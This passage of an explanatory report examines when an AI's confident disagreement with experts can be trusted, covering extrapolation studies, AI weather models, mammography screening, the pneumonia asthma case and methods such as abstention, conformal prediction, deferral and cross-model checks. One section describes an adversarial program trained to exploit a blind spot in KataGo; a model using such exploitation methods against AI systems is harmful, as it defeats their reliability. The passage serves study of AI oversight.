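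Even with ordinary images, confidence fell far too little. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle averaged 95% confidence on new pictures of the same kinds and 80% on photographs of house numbers, where it should have spread its confidence thinly over all ten answers.

### Drifting back to a constant guess

Five years later, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported what looks like the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less like the training data, their networks' outputs drifted towards a constant close to the best guess anyone could make without looking at the input. That guess is the mix of answers in the training data for a classifier, and the training average for a network trained to predict a number by minimising squared error. The drift appeared across eight datasets, with both images and text, and in several network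 designs.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. After training, the weights respond mainly to a few combinations of features found in the training inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those combinations poorly, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The biases don't depend on the input, and by the end they account for most of the output. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone came close to producing the best guess possible without seeing the input.

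The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of unfamiliar input. In their proof, Hein and colleagues scale up an input without changing its pattern, which strengthens the signal. Kang and colleagues mostly rotated, blurred or otherwise altered images, or used sketches in place of photographs, which weakened the match with what the network had learned. An overseer therefore has more reason to worry about an extreme answer when the input contains an absurdly large number than when it is an odd-looking picture.

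An AI whose answers drift towards the average on unfamiliar cases can still dissent sharply from experts. Suppose an AI learned to predict the depth of the water table from sites where the average depth was 25 metres, and it now answers about 25 at any site with strange geology. Nobody will notice that it has stopped using the site's survey data if hydrologists put the depth at 24 metres, but the same answer will look like a sharp disagreement if they put it at 90. The sign of this error is that the AI's answer lies near its training average. An answer of 200 metres would need a different explanation.

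The constant guess can also be extreme. If a network learned from screening records in which 0.75% of women had cancer, its constant guess is that a woman is 99.25% likely to be clear. For a rare condition, the network can therefore give the same number for a case it can't assess as for one that is almost certainly clear.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant guess, as expected, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, and the predicted ages rose as the noise increased. They suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. A corrupted input can therefore shift a system's output far in one direction if the damage resembles a meaningful feature.

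### Newer models and human mistakes

The networks in both studies are small by current standards. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and newer image classifiers on unfamiliar data. The older ones went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the images grew less familiar. The newer ones tended to be underconfident on familiar images and became better calibrated or only slightly overconfident on unfamiliar ones. This is reassuring about typical unfamiliar cases, but not necessarily about the few sharpest dissents.

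Experts also struggle with strange inputs. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) graded distorted images by how much the distortion hurt human recognition, so that different distortions, such as blur and lost contrast, could be compared on one scale. They sorted 65 distortion settings, along with the undistorted images, into four bands: nearly normal, moderately hard, very hard and unrecognisable. They measured how often two viewers failed on the same images and how often both gave the same wrong answer.

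On moderately hard images, people tended to make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues think this is because mild damage often creates a "false lead" that misleads many viewers in the same way. Models made some of these mistakes too, but people's errors overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's. So when people agree about a slightly degraded image and a model dissents, the people may all be making the same mistake. On very hard images, people's mistakes varied more, so agreement among several people is harder to explain as a shared error and should count for more.

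The study measured which images humans and models got wrong, not how confident the models were. The ranking of models by how human-like their errors were also changed with difficulty. Convolutional networks, an older design, made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately hard images, but less human-like errors on very hard ones. Models trained on both images and text were among the most human-like at both levels of difficulty, but the newest of these were CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old. A model that makes human-like mistakes on slightly unusual cases may not do so on very unusual ones.

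### Storms stronger than any in training

AI weather models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can remove the extreme cases from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025) trained three versions of the model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. The first used all the data. The second left out every moment when a tropical cyclone anywhere was stronger than about Category 2, which removed a quarter of the data. The third left out a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms.

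All three versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. Sun and colleagues then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it, but the version trained without strong storms did not. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre. The central pressure of the Category 5 storms fell below 970 hectopascals, but this version's forecasts barely went below 980, close to the lowest tropical pressure in its training data. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than this, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

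The model forecast a moderate Category 3 storm when a devastating one was coming, and nothing in the output distinguished this forecast from any other. The error couldn't be predicted from the model's average accuracy either, which matched that of the versions that could forecast devastating storms.

The restricted training data included many equally low pressures from storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help because those storms draw their energy from a different physical process. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help, since versions that had lost the strong storms of only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic could still forecast many Category 5 storms there. To judge whether a case is familiar to a system, an overseer should therefore check whether the training data included cases produced by the same process, as well as values of similar size.

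Researchers disagree about how far this problem extends. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) discuss a global study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that three AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken, and by how much. Van Velthoven and colleagues object that those models produce a single forecast, trained to match the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 degrees. The best forecast of the average is 40, which will be two degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 42. Checking only those days would make a sound forecast look faulty.

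Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against the leading physics-based ensemble for 2022. The AI ensembles did better on record heat and cold at almost every forecast range. Their lead grew as heat records were broken by wider margins, but shrank on the more extreme wind records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reached the same conclusion about heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) and confirmed it with weather station readings.

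This objection doesn't explain Sun and colleagues' result, because they tested every version on the same storms. Choosing extreme storms put all the versions at the same disadvantage, but only the one trained without strong cyclones failed so badly. The ensemble results also concern less novel cases. A record for one place in one calendar month may be ordinary weather somewhere else, where the AI may have learned from it.

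Even ensembles remain weak at forecasting cyclone strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI ensemble called FGN with the physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. FGN forecast location better for about 90% of the storms, but it tended to underestimate peak winds, which the physics-based ensemble forecast more accurately. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models keep the advantage on events beyond the training range, although few of the studies covered ensembles. One of the studies examined forecasts more than two weeks ahead for the western United States. The learned models beat the physics-based ones on average, but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based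 models predicted reasonably well.

In these weather errors, the AI mostly forecasts something too ordinary, so the direction of a dissent matters. If a physics-based model and the forecasters expect an unprecedented storm and an AI expects a strong but familiar one, the AI may simply be unable to forecast anything stronger. If the AI is the one forecasting the unprecedented storm, that limitation can't explain the dissent, and the forecast deserves a closer look, though it could still be wrong for other reasons, as the ageing of speckled faces shows.

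### Move 37 and the circular groups

Go programs have produced famous dissents of both kinds. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have considered playing, and expert commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

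Part of AlphaGo had learned from human games to predict human moves, and it put the chance of a person playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. The program had correctly predicted that experts were unlikely to play the move, but it played the move because its search through possible continuations favoured it. Of the five causes, this was closest to an oversight by the experts.

AlphaGo's record was just as impressive two games later as it had been before move 37, but it responded badly to a surprising move by Lee and lost the game. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, the program still estimated its chance of winning at around 70% after its mistake on move 79, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

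Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues later found a worse failure by training an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. By 2023 the opponent was winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to form a chain of stones that closed into a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Competent amateurs can see this danger, but KataGo kept rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

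KataGo learned by playing against itself, and such rings probably arose too seldom for it to learn how to judge them. Yet it made enormous errors with confidence instead of drifting towards a cautious guess. The difference is that somebody went looking for these errors. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its outputs also moved away from the constant guess. In Hein and colleagues' tests, ordinary classifiers had an average confidence of 100% on noise that had been adjusted to raise their confidence. An overseer should therefore be more suspicious of a sharp dissent when somebody stands to gain from misleading the system, as with an insurance claim or a loan application.

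### A change of mammography machine

Inputs can also change so slightly that no single case looks odd. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. On past mammograms from 115,973 women, the software found more cancers than the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. The team then ran it alongside the usual readers at 12 London sites from November 2023 to February 2024, without letting its output affect anyone's care.

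The software gives each mammogram a score and flags those above a threshold, which the team had set using images from around 2016. Within about two weeks it was flagging far more women than expected:

| | Software, old threshold | First reader | Software, new threshold | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The team aimed to keep the software within two percentage points of the first reader. With the new threshold, it met that target at one service but missed it by a wide margin at the other.

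Kelly and colleagues point to several sources of the shift. Some sites had newer mammography machines, and in the older data the software had already flagged 10.9% of images from the newer model, compared with 6.3% from its predecessor. The human readers had also become less inclined to recall women, which widened the gap between them and the software. The software's scores had moved relative to the threshold, but it ranked cases just as well as before. In both periods, the chance that it scored a breast with cancer above one without was about 98%.

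A shift like this lowers accuracy on dissents even when the system finds as many cancers as before. Suppose the software catches eight cancers per 1,000 women. If it flags 65 of the women, about 12% of its flags are right. If it flags 120, fewer than 7% are. An overseer looking at one flagged mammogram could not tell whether it was flagged before or after the shift. But the shift would change the rate of dissent, which a screening service can measure long before it learns who has cancer. The service would need to count dissents for several weeks, because Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week.

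### Asthma patients rated as low risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to reduce healthcare costs. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset, it had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

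Another program learned readable rules from the same records, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the rule contradicted them about a whole class of patients. When the team asked them about it, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. Hospitals then admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

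A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the extra care that made the rule true. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, but they couldn't check by reading its weights. They could have repaired it for asthma, for instance by retraining it without those patients, but they couldn't find out which other similar patterns it contained. Perhaps pregnant women had also received extra care, and the network would recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

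The worry about other patterns was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a new type of readable model to 14,199 of the patients. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk and, according to the 2017 account, did the same for patients with heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive treatment.

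An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would not have gone off, because the training data included patients with asthma. Ordinary testing would also have missed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care. Predictions that they would survive were therefore mostly correct and improved the model's score.

Caruana points out that whether the pattern is right or wrong depends on how it is used. An insurer who wants to know how many patients will die under existing care should use it. But a hospital deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it, which the records couldn't show. Even if follow-up had confirmed the system's dissents on many asthma patients, that record would have misled an overseer at the hospital, because those patients survived after doctors had treated them as high risk.

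## Can software warn that a dissent is unreliable?

Besides raising alarms for unfamiliar inputs, software can flag unreliable answers in several ways. Most start from the system's own confidence, which separates hesitant answers from firm ones. This is useful in everyday work, but a sharp dissent is by definition a confident answer, so a check for low confidence would miss it.

### When a system should abstain

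*Selective prediction* means letting a system answer only when a measure of reliability is high enough, and abstain or hand over otherwise. The basic rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked in the 1950s on machines for reading printed characters. Count the cost of a wrong answer as 1 and the cost of abstaining as *c*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should abstain when

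1 − *p* > *c*

Suppose a wrong diagnosis does $10,000 of harm and a second reading costs $1,000. Then *c* is 0.1, and the system should hand over every case where its chance of error is above 10%. If *p* is accurate for each case, no other rule has a lower average cost.

In practice, *p* usually comes from the system's stated confidence. For example, the AI that gave 95% confidence to every answer was right in only three of its ten sharp dissents. Its stated chance of error is 5%, so under the rule it answers all ten. Based on its record, its chance of error on those cases is about 70%, so it should have handed over all ten, as it would have under the rule if *p* had been its accuracy on dissents.

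Researchers judge a confidence measure by drawing a *risk–coverage curve*. They rank the cases from most to least certain and let the system answer only the top share. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a system answers ten questions, and its second, seventh, ninth and tenth most confident answers are wrong. Its risk is 20% at 50% coverage and 40% at full coverage.

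| Coverage | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 60% | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 40% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Abstaining on the four least certain questions cuts the error rate among the remaining answers from 40% to 17%. Abstaining on more raises it again, because the one remaining mistake is one of the answers the system is most certain of. Few people would notice such mistakes in a larger test, because seven wrong dissents among 1,000 confident answers add only 0.7 percentage points to the error rate when the system answers every question, and 1.4 points when it answers half.

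*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) plots these curves for two small language models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. The larger model was right on 68% of all the questions, on 75% when it answered only the four-fifths it was most certain about, and on 86% when it answered only the top half. So abstaining works on average, but the smaller model was still wrong on almost 30% of the questions in its most confident third.

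### A 95% guarantee

*Conformal prediction* provides a mathematical guarantee instead of a score. It gives a range of answers wide enough to contain the truth in, say, 95% of cases. For the water table, an engineer would collect sites that the AI didn't train on and where drilling has since shown the true depth. If 95% of the AI's errors at those sites were smaller than 3 metres, the AI would report each new depth as its estimate plus or minus 3 metres. The exact method adds a small correction for the number of sites. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, but the new sites must come from the same source as the old ones.

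The 95% guarantee covers all cases taken together. The truth may fall outside the range at 50 of 1,000 sites. If the AI dissents sharply at ten sites, all ten could be among those 50. The supplier would still have met its guarantee, because the range would be wrong at all ten sharp dissents but right at 96% of the other sites.

More generally, if the guarantee allows misses in a share *α* of all cases, and dissents make up a share *q*, the miss rate among dissents can be as high as *α*/*q*, up to 100%. If dissents make up a fifth of all cases, a 95% guarantee means at least 75% of them are covered. If they make up less than 5%, every dissent could be a miss without violating the guarantee.

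An engineer could instead calibrate the range on past dissents alone. But if the AI has made *n* sharp dissents, the error on the next one is equally likely to have any rank among all *n* + 1 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the worst past error is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1). With ten past dissents that is 91%, which is too low to guarantee that the range will cover the next error 95% of the time. That guarantee requires 19 past dissents, or about 1,900 cases with known answers if the AI dissents sharply on ten cases per thousand. The range would then be as wide as the worst of the 19 errors. If the cases change in the meantime, as they did when some London sites had newer mammography machines, the guarantee no longer holds.

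### Deciding who reads the scan

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing over a case, but the expert who receives it can also be wrong. *Learning to defer* accounts for this by training a second program to hand over a case when the expert is more likely than the system to be right. According to *L2D-Clinical* (2026), Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag proved in 2020 that certain training methods lead to the best possible rule for handing over.

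*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues) describes a medical version called CoDoC. It uses the AI's scores, the clinicians' verdicts and the confirmed diagnoses from past cases to learn at which scores the AI was right more often than the clinicians. For a new case, it uses only the AI's score to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or send the case to clinicians.

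On British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers and an arbitrator, and missed no more cancers. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. These results come from past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical.

CoDoC saves work by deciding whether to accept the AI's answer before any clinician reads the scan. When it accepts, nobody finds out whether the clinicians would have disagreed. Suppose that on 1,000 scans with very high AI scores, the AI was right on 930 and the clinicians on 900. CoDoC would let the AI decide all 1,000. If 20 of those were sharp dissents and the AI was right on only five of them, sending those 20 to clinicians would raise the number of correct answers from 930 to 940. CoDoC can't identify those 20, because the AI's score is the same whether or not the clinicians agree.

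*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The ordinary method was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI alone, and radiologists with AI assistance were 92.3% accurate. The team then added a third option, sending the case to a radiologist along with the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to radiologists.

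That is a large gain, but it is weak evidence that the program can tell which individual dissents are unreliable. The program did just as well when its only input was the condition in question, and adding general image features made it worse. It had apparently learned which reader to trust for each condition, so it would treat every dissent about an enlarged heart the same way, however odd the X-ray was. The dataset was also small, and the team pooled the radiologists' opinions into one. The method also did well on two larger datasets, but there the team had to simulate both the AI and the radiologists' use of it.

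A system can also defer to another AI, but the larger model isn't always the better choice. In one *L2D-Clinical* test, on detecting harmful drug reactions in text, a large language model had an F1 score of 0.765, while BERT, a much older and smaller model, scored 0.911.

### Asking a second model

A system that is wrong and confident gives no internal warning, but another model may rate its answer as improbable. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turned this into a simple test. One model answers a question. A second model then reads the question and the answer, without writing anything itself, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the answer. Over an answer of *T* tokens, the warning score is

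exp(−(1/*T*) × the sum of log *p*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t*, given the question and the tokens before it. For a one-token answer this is just 1/*p*, so a probability of 50% gives a score of 2 and a probability of 1% gives 100. In Gorbett and Jana's example, a model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, and the high score flags the error.

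They tested this on seven small models from five families, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so chance would give 50%. On MMLU, the second model's ratings scored 73% on average, against 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. In one pairing, the first model's uncertainty scored 50%, while the second model's ratings scored 90%.

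The advantage was smaller on arithmetic, at 62% against 58%. On trivia without a supporting text, the first model's own uncertainty worked better, at 78% against 75%. The worst result came when a Qwen model checked a Mistral model that was almost exactly as accurate on trivia. Qwen's ratings scored 42%, worse than a coin toss, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 85%. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the method fails when the second model shares the first model's knowledge gaps.

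For a rare and important dissent, an overseer can justify the extra computation of having a second model work out its own answer and comparing the two. This comparison raised the score on arithmetic to 90% but barely changed the score on MMLU. Part of the gain on arithmetic probably reflects the quality of the second model, since the best checker solved 90% of those problems and the weakest models it checked solved only a quarter to a third.

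None of these questions had a right answer that most experts would reject, so the study doesn't cover correct dissents. A second model that learned the standard view from the same textbooks as the experts will give a low probability to any departure from it, right or wrong. One part of AlphaGo gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a warning score of 10,000. A low probability therefore shows that an answer is unconventional, which the overseer already knows when the dissent is sharp. A high probability is more informative, because it means a second model also rates the unconventional answer as plausible.

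### Two copies of one model

Someone who runs a model on their own computer may have no second model, but can easily make a lower-precision copy of the first. Computers store each of a model's weights as a string of bits, and using fewer bits saves memory but makes the weights less precise. Khan and T had an 8-bit copy answer each question, then ran the same question through a lower-precision copy. Their warning score was the probability that the lower-precision copy gave to answers other than the one the 8-bit copy chose.

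The rougher copy added almost nothing. For the smaller model, the copy's ratings picked out the wrong answer 68.4% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the original's own uncertainty. For the larger model, the figures were 76.6% and 76.7%. The two signals mostly rose and fell together, as one would expect from two copies of the same weights. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as rounding them.

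With 3-bit copies, the signal reversed, and strong disagreement became a weak sign that the original was correct. These copies were so damaged that they did no better than guessing. A near-random copy spreads its probability widely, so by one common measure it differed most from the original where the original was most confident, and confident answers are more often right. An overseer who used such a copy as a checker would get the most warnings on confident answers, which include every sharp dissent.

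Asking the same 8-bit model again with the answer options in a different order worked better, at 73.2%. On a question about John Stuart Mill's view of justice, the model had 89% confidence in its wrong answer, and the rougher copy still had 36%. With the options reordered, the 8-bit model's confidence in that answer fell to 9%, because it had depended on the answer's position in the list. Khan and T tested only two small models, and only on multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not hold for the systems that most overseers use.

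### Models that fail together

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to consult more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

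Models from the same company overlapped more. But accurate models also overlapped more than weak ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An overseer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that fail on the same cases.

Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every good model will give the same "wrong" answer, which would also make accurate models look more alike. Guo found many such errors among the image labels that every classifier contradicted.

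More recent tests found even stronger overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't show which one.

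*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Three such models count as about 1.2 independent ones, using the formula for the effective number of experts, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77). The paper gives correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2 three people would count as 2.1. Part of the models' correlation must come from surprising outcomes, so it overstates how much the models share faulty reasoning.

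A worked example shows how much this weakens a second opinion. Suppose a system is right in 30% of its sharp dissents on four-option questions. An overseer consults a second model that is right 70% of the time, and it gives the same answer. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second gives any particular wrong answer 10% of the time. The chance that the dissent is right becomes

(0.3 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1)

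or 75%. Now suppose that when the first model is wrong, the second is wrong 60% of the time, and that it then picks the same wrong option 60% of the time. It will repeat the first model's mistake in 36% of those cases, and its agreement raises the chance from 30% to only 45%. If it picks the same wrong option 87% of the time, as in the Colombian test, the chance is 36%, hardly better than before.

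Agreement among models can also hide the fact that a case is ambiguous. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, gave eight image classifiers pictures that many people had already labelled. In a set of animal and vehicle pictures, all eight models gave the same answer on 50.4% of the pictures while the people were divided. That figure overstates the problem, because about 50 people labelled each picture and one careless click counted as division. But the share was still 33.5% in a set of facial expressions, where at most ten people labelled each picture. The developers had trained every model on a single label per picture, so training did not reward the models for representing doubt.

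### A panel of different models

Some researchers want to build panels of models that differ from one another. In Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Farhad Abtahi describes MEDLEY, a proposal to run many medical models side by side and show doctors where they disagree, instead of merging their answers into one. The models would come from different teams and be trained on different populations, and each would come with a description of its training data. A model trained on East Asian patients might recognise conditions that one trained on northern European patients overlooks.

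Abtahi's team built a demonstration in which more than 30 language models diagnosed fictional patients. Agreement among the models ranged from about 48% on complex conditions to over 90% on well-established diagnoses. In one case, a single model trained on data from the eastern Mediterranean flagged a genetic condition that all the others missed, and a majority vote would have discarded its answer.

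MEDLEY is still a proposal, and Abtahi says these are observations from synthetic cases, not validated clinical findings. The example also doesn't show how many other lone flags were false. If each of 30 models independently raised a false alarm on 2% of patients, about 45% of patients would have at least one, and doctors would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

To avoid overwhelming doctors, the default screen would show only the consensus and a measure of uncertainty, and doctors would have to open the minority views. But if one model out of 30 dissents, agreement is still 97%, so the case would look settled and the dissent could easily stay hidden when it matters most. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that models from different companies or with different designs can still make the same errors, so anyone who assembles such a panel should measure how much the models' errors overlap.

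### Letting outcomes decide between two models

When two models disagree on many cases, outcomes can show which one is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) proves that two models can't both fit the data and still disagree widely about a large share of people. Its procedure, Reconcile, collects the cases where the two models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount, then splits them by which model gives the higher probability. Within each group, the models' average probabilities must also differ, and data can be used to check an average, though not the true probability for one person.

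Suppose an AI and a hospital's existing risk score each forecast each patient's chance of developing an illness. Their forecasts differ by more than 20 percentage points for 1,000 of 10,000 patients. To keep the numbers simple, everyone in a group gets the same forecast.

| Group | Patients | AI | Risk score | Share who fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI higher | 600 | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| AI lower | 400 | 15% | 45% | 20% |

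In the first group the forecasts are 30 points apart, so whatever happened to these patients, at least one forecast had to be wrong by 15 points or more. In fact 25% fell ill, so the AI was 25 points too high and the risk score 5 points too low. Reconcile repairs the model and group with the largest value of

share of all patients × (size of the error)²

For the AI in the first group, this is 0.06 × 0.25², or 0.00375. The next largest value is 0.0025, for the risk score in the second group. The procedure therefore lowers the AI's forecast by 25 points, to 25%, for all 600 patients. Roth and colleagues prove that the AI's Brier score then improves by exactly 0.00375, for instance from 0.150 to about 0.146. The two models now agree to within 5 points on these patients.

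If the hospital wants the models to differ on less than 1% of patients, it runs a second round, which corrects the risk score that was 25 points too high in the second group. The models then agree on every patient. Each model had been badly wrong in one direction, which an overall comparison would have hidden. The outcomes must be ones that neither model was trained on, because a model may have memorised its training data.

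Every repair reduces error, but the procedure stops when the models agree, whether or not they are right. It also takes the recorded outcomes at face value. On the pneumonia records, it would have "corrected" any model that rated asthmatics as high risk, because the asthmatics in the data had survived.

As in the Clemente problem, a repair can also make individual forecasts worse. If the AI had given 95% to ten of the 600 patients and all ten fell ill, the same 25-point cut would lower those forecasts to 70%.

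*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,517 runs of the procedure on data about income, credit, crime and similar subjects. Each pair of models had similar accuracy, but their predictions differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of cases. The theory allowed for hundreds or thousands of rounds, but the procedure never needed more than seven. It nearly always removed every disagreement of that size, and the models became more accurate.

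Behzad and colleagues also reconciled the models in larger collections one after another, while replacing more and more of them with random guessers. Two or three guessers were enough to spoil a majority vote. The reconciled model stayed accurate as long as one sound model remained, because the procedure relies on outcomes rather than the number of models on each side. That is encouraging for cases where a lone dissenter is right. The result depended somewhat on the order of the models, and in some tests a plain average of all the models had a lower error. All the data came in tables, though the researchers argue that this shouldn't matter because the procedure uses only the predictions.

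### What about Kasey?

Roth and colleagues raise the main objection to their own method. If two reconciled models agree to within one percentage point on 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%, he has little reason to care about their agreement. The researchers concede that they "can say nothing about Kasey's true individual probability."

Most sharp dissents are in Kasey's position. The outcomes of 600 patients are enough to estimate the average to within about 3.5 percentage points, which is more than enough to refute a forecast of 50%. But if three of ten sharp dissents turned out right, that can't refute a model that forecasts 20% or one that forecasts 50%. More data would shrink the leftover group, but slowly. Under Roth and colleagues' guarantee, shrinking it from 1% of people to 0.1% takes about 1,000 times as many cases, because the number needed grows with the cube of the reduction.

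A hospital may still be able to combine its rare dissents with those of other hospitals. If many of the cases share a feature, as the asthma patients did, the hospitals can check the dissents in that group against patient outcomes. They can't check truly isolated cases this way.

Roth and colleagues can promise that there won't be many people like Kasey, so an organisation can spend far more time on each of them than it could on everybody. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts. Where one outcome is clearly better for the person, as in a parole hearing, the organisation could instead use whichever forecast favours them. When an AI sharply dissents, experts have usually given their opinion already, so the extra time is better spent gathering evidence that neither they nor the AI has seen, such as the further imaging that confirmed the cancer in the German screening case.

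## What did follow-up find when AI contradicted radiologists?

Breast screening programmes have the best record of how AI dissents turn out, because they can often gather evidence that neither the radiologists nor the software had at first. Most European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, usually without seeing each other's verdict. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference, like the one that considered the 69-year-old German woman's mammogram, dismisses the finding or *recalls* the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy (the removal of a tissue sample). An *interval cancer* is one found after a clear screening result but before the next scheduled screening, which is typically two years later. For women who were not recalled, interval cancers are the main early sign that a clear result was wrong.

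### Alerts on 2,233 mammograms

The most detailed figures come from PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using Vara MG, a commercial mammogram viewer with AI support. The AI selected roughly the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations but showed no warning at first. If the radiologist read one of these as normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

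The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, fewer than one in a hundred. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them. That led to 541 recalls, and 204 of the recalled women had cancer.

At least 9.1% of these dissents were therefore right. Among all the women screened with AI support, 0.64% had cancer, so cancer was about fourteen times as common among women with an alert. The fairer comparison is with women whom a radiologist had cleared, and that multiple is higher because fewer of them have cancer. Yet 2,029 of the 2,233 alerts led to no cancer diagnosis. An overseer who acted only when the software was probably right would have ignored every alert, including the 204 that led to a cancer diagnosis.

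The software also tagged more than half of all examinations as normal, but radiologists still sent 8,032 of those to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. Always accepting the "normal" tag would have spared 1,885 women a needless recall but missed 20 cancers, or one for every 94 needless recalls avoided. Radiologists who used the software could see the tag before they read the images, which may have made them less inclined to disagree with it.

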